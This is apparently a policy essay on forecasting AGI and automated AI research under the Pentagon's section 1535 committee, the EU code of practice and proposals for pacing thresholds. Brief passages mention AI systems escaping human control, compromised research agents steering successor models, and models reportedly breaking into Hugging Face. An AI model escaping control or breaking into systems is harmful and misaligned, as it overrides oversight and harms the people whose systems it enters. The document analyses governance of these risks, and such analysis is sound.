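| Adversaries | Their progress towards AGI | Their use of AI in general, including any pursuit of AGI |
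| Policy for systems beyond today's | Not required | Required |
| Money | Resources needed, including loans and purchase commitments | Broad resource needs |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report and end date | January 31 and December 31, 2027 | The same |

Most of these changes broadened the committee's job, and the change from "current" to "forecasted" makes it clearer that officials have to look ahead. But removing the definition of AGI was a mistake, because section 1535 uses the term repeatedly. Rounds's definition was loose, since almost any system could have the "potential" to match people, but the committee could have tightened it.

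### Analysis without probabilities

The law requires analysis of a forecast trajectory but does not require probabilities, dates or scoring, so a report calling AGI "plausible in the medium term" would comply.

The committee could do better without a new law. It could define a few milestones and give the probability of each by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035. For adversaries, it could estimate the chance that a Chinese model will lead a named capability index by a certain date. If these numbers went into the unclassified part of the report, anyone could score them later. Outside scoring matters because the committee expires at the end of 2027, 11 months after the report is due, and won't be able to check most of its predictions itself.

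Some of the best evidence about adversaries will be secret, and the law allows a classified annex. But a probability reveals much less than the intelligence behind it, so the committee could often publish the probability and keep the intelligence in the annex.

### Has the committee met?

*The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that by June 30, 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee. The department may still have met the deadline, since the law doesn't require it to tell Congress or the public when the committee starts work.

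Even if the committee started on time, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the job to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies Congress and postpones the hard disagreements. They also note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems, so this one could work if a few members put time into it.

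Pressure from Congress would help. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee in March 2026 and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), presents the committee mainly as a way to compete with China.

Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) says the committee could be highly consequential because very capable AI systems in military settings might escape human control. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also advises the government on how to test such systems, so it has some interest in the subject getting attention.

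The House and Senate drafts of the next defence act cover autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI, but Basumallik and colleagues mention no changes to the committee. In June, Pat Harrigan, the Republican co-sponsor of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, filed an amendment that would make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for preparing the department for AGI (House Rules Committee, 2026). If Congress adopts something like it, an official would be in charge of that work after the committee expires.

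The White House's Super Intelligence Force has a job that overlaps with the committee's. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as one of the force's leaders. His post also gives him a seat on the committee. He could take the committee's forecasts directly to the White House, or the new force could draw away attention that the committee needs.

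### What AI developers must estimate under the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm) from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security includes a forecasting duty.

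A company that signs the code has to write a safety framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier has to be above any that the company's models have reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It has to do this for four risks in particular: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation of people.

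The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company has to justify it, explaining the assumptions and uncertainties behind it, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes with other developers. After a model is on sale, the company must also try to collect information that improves the estimate.

This duty is more precise than the Pentagon committee's, but a company could still write "between 2027 and 2030" and give no probability. If the model arrived in 2031, the company would clearly have been wrong, but if it arrived in 2028, nobody could tell whether the forecast was good or just wide. Asking for a probability with every range would fix this.

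METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, has a better format. For each risk, the company would give its 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates for when it will pass its current tier, followed by its reasons. METR left the numbers blank, but one can work out roughly how a company might fill them in.

One of METR's example tiers is a model that succeeds half the time at realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. METR updated the template in August 2025, when GPT-5 had just come out. On the later version of METR's scale, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours. Getting from there to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings:

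| Doubling time | Time to reach eight hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | About 3.5 months |
| 131 days | About 5 months |
| 196 days | About 8 months |

The following March, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so a range of 3.5 to 8 months would have been correct. That range benefits from hindsight, because METR published these doubling times in January 2026. A careful company would have given a wider range, because an error of a factor of two in the starting horizon moves the date by one doubling time, or 3 to 6.5 months, and because METR's test tasks are tidier than realistic projects.

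The example also shows how quickly a company can reach a tier that seems far off. Companies must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works. On any of these trends, a company that waited for the yearly review would have passed the tier before reconsidering the date.

### Other forward-looking reports

Companies must also write a report on each model before they sell it. The report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems, and how its future models may differ from current ones. It also covers how the company expects to use the model in AI development.

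This gives the EU some information about AI research automation. But Samwald and colleagues ask only for a high-level description, so one company might report that AI does 40% of its research while another writes that AI "supports" its researchers. Officials could not build an indicator from such answers, which is partly why Chan and colleagues consider the code inadequate for monitoring automated research.

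Companies generally have to update the report every six months for their most capable models on the market. If they all answered the same few numerical questions each time, the EU would start to build a regular series of answers.

### Who signed and who reads the estimates

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the forecasting duty. Meta isn't on the list, and neither is any Chinese developer.

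An April version of the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names, but the companies no longer on it were small and had no frontier models. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so most signatories don't have to forecast anything.

The forecasts go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies must give the office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The Commission's page on the code lists who signed but gives none of their estimates.

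The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the code's signatories. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce's third meeting considered combining different companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry. This would be valuable because averages are usually more accurate than individual forecasts and could be published without revealing any one company's plans. But each company defines its own tiers, so the office would first have to get them to forecast the same event.

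CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which summarizes the next meeting in July, does not mention the forecasts.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies that signed the code, the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow it.

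So a signatory that leaves out its estimates now risks enforcement action. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. That should discourage outright lies, such as telling the Commission "not before 2029" when the company is planning internally for 2027.

These powers are much less useful against a forecast that is merely optimistic. The code treats information about future developments as "subject to change", and it would be unfair to fine a company for an honest mistake. The Commission also can't easily demand the same estimate from Meta, which hasn't signed the code. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, but they can do so in other ways, and the act doesn't require a forecast of when a model will reach a given tier.

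### Reasons to shade the answer

| | Section 1535 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | Senior defence officials | Developers that signed |
| What they forecast | Progress towards AGI, including by adversaries | When their own models will reach the next risk tier |
| Inside information | Intelligence, and whatever companies share | The company's own plans and tests |
| Form | Analysis | Date ranges or probability distributions, with reasons |
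| How often | One report | Reviewed at least yearly |
| Who reads it | Congress, and the public in part | The AI Office |
| Scoring afterwards | Not required | Not required |
| What follows | Nothing automatic | Safeguards before going further, with possible fines |

The code gives a company a reason to forecast a late date for a risk becoming unacceptable. If the company can foresee that this will happen soon, it has to deal with the risk before it continues, for example by tightening security or restricting access to a model. Forecasting an early date therefore makes it spend money sooner. Anthropic's August statement about how much AI had sped up its research shows how a company can slant an answer without saying anything false.

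Pentagon officials have different incentives. The armed services compete for money, and a frightening estimate of China's progress could help them get it. But officials may prefer to play down the risks of the Pentagon's own AI, because their leadership wants to move fast. In a January strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A committee of his subordinates is unlikely to forecast that imperfect alignment will be a serious problem by 2028, even if some of its members believe it.

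Confidentiality can make a company more candid with the AI Office than with the public, since competitors and investors won't see its answer. But it can also make the company less honest, because outsiders can't notice when its answers are too optimistic three years in a row.

The AI Office could notice, and scoring the forecasts would be cheap. Suppose six companies forecast four risks each and give a median date for all of them. That makes 24 forecasts, and if the medians are well calibrated, the companies should pass about half of the tiers before the median dates. If they pass 18 of the 24 early, officials would have good reason to treat the next round of dates as too late. (The test would be weaker than the number suggests, because one industry-wide surprise could make most of the forecasts wrong at once.)

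The companies also decide whether their models have reached a tier, so they effectively grade their own forecasts. The AI Office can check this to some extent, since each model report must include the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. A company could also redraw its tiers before it reaches one, but it would have to record the change and the reason in a changelog, which the office could compare with the earlier forecast.

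Some companies' frameworks also have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them avoid the consequences and go further if a competitor has already released something dangerous. At the July meeting, the AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. But if several companies expected to reach the same tier at about the same time, each might plan to use the others as its excuse.

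### The America First Policy Institute's proposals

American officials could get similar forecasts without copying EU law. Mahmood (2026) proposes two federal "hubs of strategic foresight" in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. One would be CAISI, with $50 million to $100 million a year. The other would be the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Mahmood wants Congress to write into law and give more influence over other agencies.

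CAISI would become a "frontier analysis unit". Companies could voluntarily send it confidential reports on where AI development is going. It would also help decide what intelligence agencies should find out about foreign AI. Every quarter it would report to the national security adviser, the cabinet and congressional leaders on AI progress and competition, with a classified annex.

Mahmood argues that the government could have foreseen today's energy shortages. By 2022 at the latest, researchers could extrapolate how much computing power AI would need, and a small office could have warned the White House in time to speed up permits for power plants.

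The energy example is a good one, and tournament results also suggest that extending a trend is hard to beat. But in hindsight it is easy to find a trend that continued. An office in 2022 would have had dozens of trends to choose from, and some would have flattened. Judging how well such an office forecasts requires recording its predictions beforehand, and the brief doesn't require probabilities or scoring either.

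A quarterly report would still be a clear improvement on the Pentagon committee's single one. Twelve reports over three years would show officials how the estimates changed, and the early forecasts would have started to resolve. The brief also shows that people can want foresight for different reasons. Mahmood wants it so that the government can remove regulations before they slow companies down, while the EU code is meant to ensure that safeguards are in place before a model becomes dangerous.

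OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have already agreed to give the EU estimates of when their models will pass the next tier. Sharing the same estimates with CAISI would take very little extra work, and American officials would then know as much as European ones about when these American companies expect to reach it.

### Does planning for AGI distract from AI in use?

Another objection is that officials shouldn't spend time on AGI while they struggle to manage the AI they already have. The 2026 defence act gives this some support. Section 1533 requires a separate Pentagon team to develop a standard method for assessing the models the department uses. The method is due in June 2027, and the first full assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028, about 11 months after the AGI report. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, so a powerful system that only a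 few officers use might never be assessed.

Jim Mitre, who helped set up the Pentagon's AI office, makes a case for preparing that doesn't depend on AGI being near in RAND's interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). Asked for the most plausible scenario for the next five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." He thinks AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be large enough to justify thinking through the choices beforehand. A few meetings a year among senior officials take little effort compared with those consequences.

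Forecasting and measurement also conflict less than the objection implies. To forecast when a model will reach the next risk tier, someone first has to measure which tier it is in, and the EU code puts both tasks in the same framework, alongside duties to monitor models on the market and report serious incidents. In the Pentagon, the two tasks compete mostly for people. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team that assesses current models and also sits on the futures committee, which has no staff of its own. Congress could reduce the competition by paying for a few analysts for the committee.

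## Acting without a reliable date: probabilities, scenarios and thresholds

The Pentagon's committee and the EU's AI Office should soon have more forecasts of AI progress, but probably no date they can rely on. Officials have to plan anyway. They can act on a probability, choose measures that do reasonably well however AI develops, or agree now on what they will do if an indicator reaches a certain level.

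### Acting on a probability

The cost-loss rule comes from weather forecasting. A council deciding whether to grit its roads tonight doesn't need to know whether they will freeze. It should send out the lorries if the probability of ice, p, is higher than the cost of gritting, C, divided by the loss that gritting would avoid, L:

p > C / L

Suppose a government could spend $200 million on protecting hospitals against AI systems that can carry out an entire cyberattack on their own. If such attacks come within three years, the protection would avoid $2 billion of damage. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is then 10%. If forecasters put the probability of such attacks at 20%, the expected loss from doing nothing is $400 million, twice the cost of the protection. If they put it at 5%, the expected loss is only $100 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

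L is the loss that the measure avoids, which may be much less than the total damage. If the protection stopped only 40% of the damage, L would be $800 million and C/L would be 25%, so a 20% forecast would no longer justify the spending.

Officials can also use the rule to see which disagreements they can ignore. In the trial that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. A preparation that costs 5% of the loss it would avoid is worth making at either probability, but one that costs 15% is worth making only at the experts' probability. Officials could therefore start with the cheaper preparation while the disagreement continues.

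The rule works badly for the most extreme risks. If L is the death of much of humanity, almost any probability justifies almost any cost, and the decision depends on whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. No forecaster has a track record with probabilities that small.

It also assumes that officials can't change the probability. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests this is one reason decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. Officials who know that an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular policy would make it less likely. The review recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change with a different level of investment. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips,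 then became a target that the industry planned around. An official forecast that AI will automate research by 2028 might encourage investors to fund that automation.

Finally, the rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait and learn more. If the government in the hospital example waits until it knows whether the danger is real, there is an 80% chance that it never has to pay anything. If the danger is real, the government either still has time to buy the protection for $200 million or is too late and loses $2 billion. Waiting is cheaper on average as long as the chance of being too late, if the danger is real, is below about 44%. A government that can act in weeks is less likely to be too late than one that needs two years, so it can wait for better evidence much more often.

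### Acting across scenarios

A government that doesn't trust any of the probabilities can test its plans against several scenarios instead. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses this approach for the years up to 2030, and the OECD has drawn up similar scenarios, deliberately without probabilities. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) builds on both and proposes that public bodies design rules that would still work if progress slowed, continued or sped up.

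As the RAND review points out, defence ministries already prepare for a possible war over Taiwan without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. They pick scenarios that are plausible, very consequential and hard to handle unprepared. The review warns against planning only for comfortable futures, and says that tools made for a difficult scenario often work in easier ones too.

One way to compare options across scenarios is to look at regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best available option for that scenario. The numbers below are invented. They give the total cost in billions of dollars, including both the policy and any damage from AI:

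| Option | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| Modest preparation | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Strict limits now | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Modest preparation is never more than $2 billion worse than the best choice, so a government could pick it without deciding how likely each scenario is. But the result still depends on guesses. If modest preparation did nothing to limit the damage from an acceleration, so that it cost $20 billion in that scenario instead of $9 billion, its largest regret would be $13 billion and strict limits would look better. Someone could also make strict limits look better by adding a sufficiently terrible scenario, however unlikely.

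In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues look for policy options that work well across a range of paths that AI research automation could take. They find that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, even at companies where AI writes most of the new code.

They also point out that AI systems doing research inside a company already have the same access as a trusted employee to its code, data and models, so someone who compromised one of them could subtly influence how the company's future models develop. Securing these systems looks like a good investment however fast AI progresses, because it protects the company's secrets even if progress stalls and becomes much more important if progress accelerates.

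Some policies do not need a scenario. The RAND review suggests that job programmes can respond to layoffs and productivity changes as they appear, while safety measures should follow what the systems can do. Waiting for effects to appear seems right for jobs, because a government that reacts a year late can still help people, but it is riskier for cyberattacks.

Scenario planning can also be too slow. Four leading developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and the International AI Safety Report needed two interim updates that year because annual publication was too infrequent. The RAND review acknowledges that if the forecasts with the shortest timelines are right, events may overtake much of the preparation it recommends.

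### Acting on a threshold

Officials who rely on scenarios alone still have to work out which one they are in, and they could argue about that until it is too late to act. They can avoid this by choosing in advance a threshold level for an indicator and the action that will follow when it is reached. Xavier wants public bodies to have "if-then" triggers that automatically tighten access to an AI system, start an independent review or suspend its use.

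The RAND review gives two examples of thresholds that should make governments reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off. The first is reached when an AI system completes weeks-long software projects without help, and the second when AI automates more than half of AI research.

A threshold can also help people who disagree about the future reach a deal. Those who think AI will never automate most research can accept strict rules that apply only if it does, because they expect the rules never to take effect.

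### The letter from AI company employees

The fullest attempt to design such thresholds for AI research began with "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

On August 6, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper for the Institute for Progress, the think tank that wants CAISI to get at least $84 million a year. They take "pace" to mean the ability to limit the speed of automated AI research. They found that the letter makes three claims and gives little specific justification for any of them.

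The first claim is that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. Fist and colleagues consider this uncertain but supported by evidence. For example, in one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In a simple forecasting model from METR, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The evidence is weaker for "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments.

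In August it was also unclear whether automation had sped up AI progress at all. Anthropic's tests suggested it had, while Epoch AI's showed no recent change. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This makes it more plausible that automation had sped up progress, but a company can double its pace and still be far from full automation.

The second claim is that automating AI research would pose serious risks. Fist and colleagues think it could, but the arguments they found are mostly qualitative. AI might help attackers faster than defenders could respond, especially in biology, where weaknesses take longer to fix than in software. Companies might lose control of models that improve faster than their safeguards. A company might also gain a great deal of power by keeping its best models to itself. Fist and colleagues cite the Dutch East India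 Company, which won a monopoly on nutmeg in the 17th century by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. This is good evidence that companies can abuse power, but it doesn't show that AI would give one company that much power.

The third claim is that building the option to pace is a good way to address those risks. They don't reject this claim, but say it depends on how governments build the option. In their shorter article, Fist and colleagues admit they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

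### Low-regret policy

Because of this uncertainty, the Institute for Progress recommends only measures that meet five criteria. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
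- avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

The third criterion is the same idea as low regret in the scenario table. The group found 23 measures that it thinks meet all five:

| Area | Number of measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A law on incident reports and whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | More money and independence for CAISI |
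| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines that include thresholds |
| Verification technology | 6 | A data centre whose use outsiders can fully check |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics |
| The US lead over China | 7 | Tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Guidelines developed jointly with China |

The largest group of measures has the weakest connection to pacing. Fist and colleagues argue that a bigger lead over China would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. But two of the seven measures would also speed AI up, by providing more electricity and data centres. If a future government never used the extra time to slow down, those measures would have made the original problem worse.

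### What companies would disclose

The Institute for Progress wants more information in five categories: general AI progress, how well AI does research tasks, how far each company has automated its research, how companies manage the risks (including any incidents), and the documents that describe how a model should behave. The category on automated research includes some figures that no company routinely publishes, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review each type of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

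The group would leave the first three categories to voluntary publication. It wants laws only for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour. Bills in Congress already cover most of these. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and to say whether it involved internal use of a model. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models with a demonstrated ability to substantially speed up AI research. By contrast, the state laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

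Voluntary reporting is a serious weakness in a plan built on thresholds. Officials can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold for automated research unless they have its figures, and a company close to the threshold would have the most reason to stop publishing them. The compulsory reporting to regulators that Chan and colleagues suggest would suit the plan better. The Institute for Progress also proposes placing CAISI staff inside the companies, which could give officials some of the missing information if the companies let them in.

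### Pacing in two steps

Fist and colleagues divide pacing into two steps. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from that research. The company could use those resources to serve more customers and develop new applications, or work on making models safer and society more resilient.

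Pacing in this sense could still allow much faster progress than today's. Anthropic's Mythos model was a big jump in hacking ability, and pacing would aim to prevent jumps of that size from coming every week or day.

Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, CAISI would write guidelines on where to set the thresholds, how closely people must supervise automated research, and how to move resources without ruining the companies. But the institute doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to the guidelines. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, and the institute thinks most of the value is in the planning.

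This caution is understandable when the evidence is so thin, but it makes a threshold much less useful. If nobody has agreed on the response in advance, the companies, Congress and the White House will have to argue about all of it after the threshold is crossed, when they have the least time. Jack Clark, who covered the plan in his newsletter Import AI (2026), expects outcomes to be worse if there are fewer options for dealing with self-improving AI. A plan that has only been written down adds an option, but nobody could use it quickly.

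A company could also easily reverse the move by switching its computers from serving customers back to research within a day, so officials would have to keep checking. Six of the 23 measures concern verification, partly for this reason and partly because American companies could fall behind Chinese ones if only the United States enforced limits.

### The arithmetic of delay

The longer a response takes, the lower the threshold that triggers it has to be. If an indicator doubles every D months and a law takes T months to come into effect, the indicator will grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) in that time. Over 24 months, an indicator that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold.

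Fist and colleagues use doubling times of seven months for software and five for cyber security, which would mean 28-fold growth in cyber security over the same 24 months. Their software figure is close to METR's slowest trend, and the more recent trends are much faster.

Take RAND's example of software projects that last several weeks, and suppose a government wants its response in force when the 50% time horizon reaches three working weeks, or 120 hours. The table shows how long the horizon can be when officials start work:

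| Time needed to respond | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 4 months | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (a new law) | 1.9 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 months | 15 hours | 37 hours |
| 6 months | 42 hours | 66 hours |
| 1 month (an order under existing law) | 101 hours | 109 hours |

It is already too late to start drafting a new law that would take effect before the time horizon reaches 120 hours. The best model had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tests by May 2026. From there, the horizon would reach 120 hours around April 2027 on the faster trend and January 2028 on the slower one. A law that Congress started drafting in May 2026 would take effect in May 2028.

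Congress could therefore set a much lower threshold, but one of two hours would have started the process in 2025, when few members would have seen a reason to act. The better solution is to pass the legislation, which is the slow part, beforehand. It could require companies to report the indicator, let an agency set and revise the threshold, and specify what the agency may do once a company crosses it. Only the agency's action would then have to wait for the evidence, and that action might take a month. The EU is closest to this, since the European Commission can already restrict a model without new legislation, although the companies define their own risk tiers.

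Measurement takes time too. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and an indicator that doubles every four months grows by about 55% in that time. Officials would have to add the measurement time, and any delay before they get the data, to the response time.

An indicator that can't exceed 100% needs a different calculation. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research led by its AI rose by 25 percentage points in about six months, to 26% in August 2026. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would pass RAND's 50% level around February 2027. The remaining tasks may be harder to automate, but the rise would have to slow to a quarter of that rate for a law that takes 24 months, begun in August 2026, to be in place before the share reaches 50%.

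Better algorithms also make a threshold based on training compute outdated. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 9 to 3,600 over two years. If one company trained a model just above the Great American AI Act draft's limit of 10^26 operations, another might match it two years later with about 10^25 operations, or only 3 × 10^22 on the fastest estimate. The draft's frontier rules wouldn't cover the second model. Lawmakers would have to lower the limit regularly or let an agency do so.

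### The case for acting earlier

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should act well before any clear warning because some mistakes would be hard to undo. Companies' political influence can decline again, and a country that refuses inspections can later accept them. But AI chips would be difficult to find once they were scattered among hidden sites, and it would be almost impossible to make the world forget a better training method or to get rid of a dangerous model.

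A model is hard to get rid of because running it takes far less hardware than training it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the trained model. The files for the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that no copies remained.

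This is a problem for the two-step version of pacing. If officials wait until an AI system can automate research and then ask its developer to use it for something else, the system will still exist, and a thief or rival government with a copy could use it to find better algorithms without a large training run. So Barnett wants governments to be able to restrain development before anyone builds such a system.

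He also thinks nobody can see the points of no return. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or exactly what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. He therefore recommends five steps now:

- track AI chips, including with location features built into new ones
- keep chip production concentrated in a few countries and factories
- develop ways to check what chips are being used for
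- require companies to report capabilities, incidents and their stocks of hardware
- start building trust with China through diplomacy

None of these steps would stop AI development, and several resemble measures in the Institute for Progress plan. The clearest difference is that Barnett would make companies report their models' capabilities.

A weakness of the argument from invisible points of no return is that it works equally well in any year. It could have justified strict limits in 2020, and it gives governments no way to tell when to move from preparing to restraining. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" systems is also very broad. It includes any system that could substantially help to develop a harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Some people might already put today's best models in it.

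The hospital example shows why his case for the modest steps is stronger. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of being too late is low, and for some of these steps it is high. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, so tracking chips will probably never be easier. The steps do have drawbacks, though. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. This would make the chips easier to track, but it would also give those companies more power, which the Institute for Progress criteria are partly meant to prevent.

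### The case against binding thresholds

Critics of binding thresholds can point out that AI benchmarks are a poor guide to danger, as even *The Closing Window* accepts. AI abilities are also uneven. The RAND review notes that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

Anthropic set a threshold in advance, but this did not produce agreement about what reaching it meant. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the company told investors shortly before METR's November assessment that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Some people in AI safety said METR's findings made them feel physically ill. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind replied that the published evidence lacked rigour, or that Anthropic's capabilities were growing because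 it was spending so much more on computing power, although METR had rejected that explanation for the acceleration.

A threshold doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If a time horizon that doubles every four months is wrong by a factor of two, the government responds about four months early or late. Waiting for a clear signal before drafting a law can make the response two years late. But even an exact threshold doesn't help if the indicator measures the wrong thing, and officials may learn nothing about biological weapons from a long time horizon on software tasks. For a rule about a specific danger, they should use a test of that danger, such as AISI's cyber tests.

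Companies can also manipulate an indicator. The RAND review describes how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a public ranking of AI models. Meta wanted a high score, but under a binding threshold a company would want a low one, which it could get by testing its model carelessly or leaving out its best system. Secret tests, multiple indicators and protection for whistleblowers would make this harder. A company that hid its results would need its researchers to keep quiet, and some might not, given that more than 1,300 people in the industry have already signed a letter asking for the ability to slow it down.

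The most important objection is probably that thresholds could trigger expensive rules for harms that never occur. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, raises the concern that fear of self-improving AI is leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. He thinks these policies could block progress in medicine and ignore the harm to growth and national security. He compares this to climate campaigners who began by opposing carbon emissions and ended up opposing energy use. But he supports laws that would keep people in control of AI development, so he might accept a threshold based on human oversight rather than speed.

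A government can limit the cost of false alarms by using the cost-loss rule to match its response to the evidence. Suppose a harm would cost $2 billion. A $10 million audit that would prevent half of the damage is worth ordering if the probability of harm is above 1%. Forcing a company to move most of its research computing to other work might prevent all the damage, but if that cost $1 billion, the probability would have to be above 50%. So officials should order audits and closer supervision at a low probability, and limit research only at a much higher one. The limits could also expire after a few months unless officials showed that the danger remained.

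Companies may face expensive rules even without thresholds. Fist and colleagues expect voters to demand action if AI causes serious harm, and they fear that politicians would respond with crude measures. Members of Congress have already proposed a ban on new AI data centres, which would slow both dangerous research and hospital software. A company that dislikes thresholds might still prefer one it had years to prepare for over a ban written hastily after a disaster.
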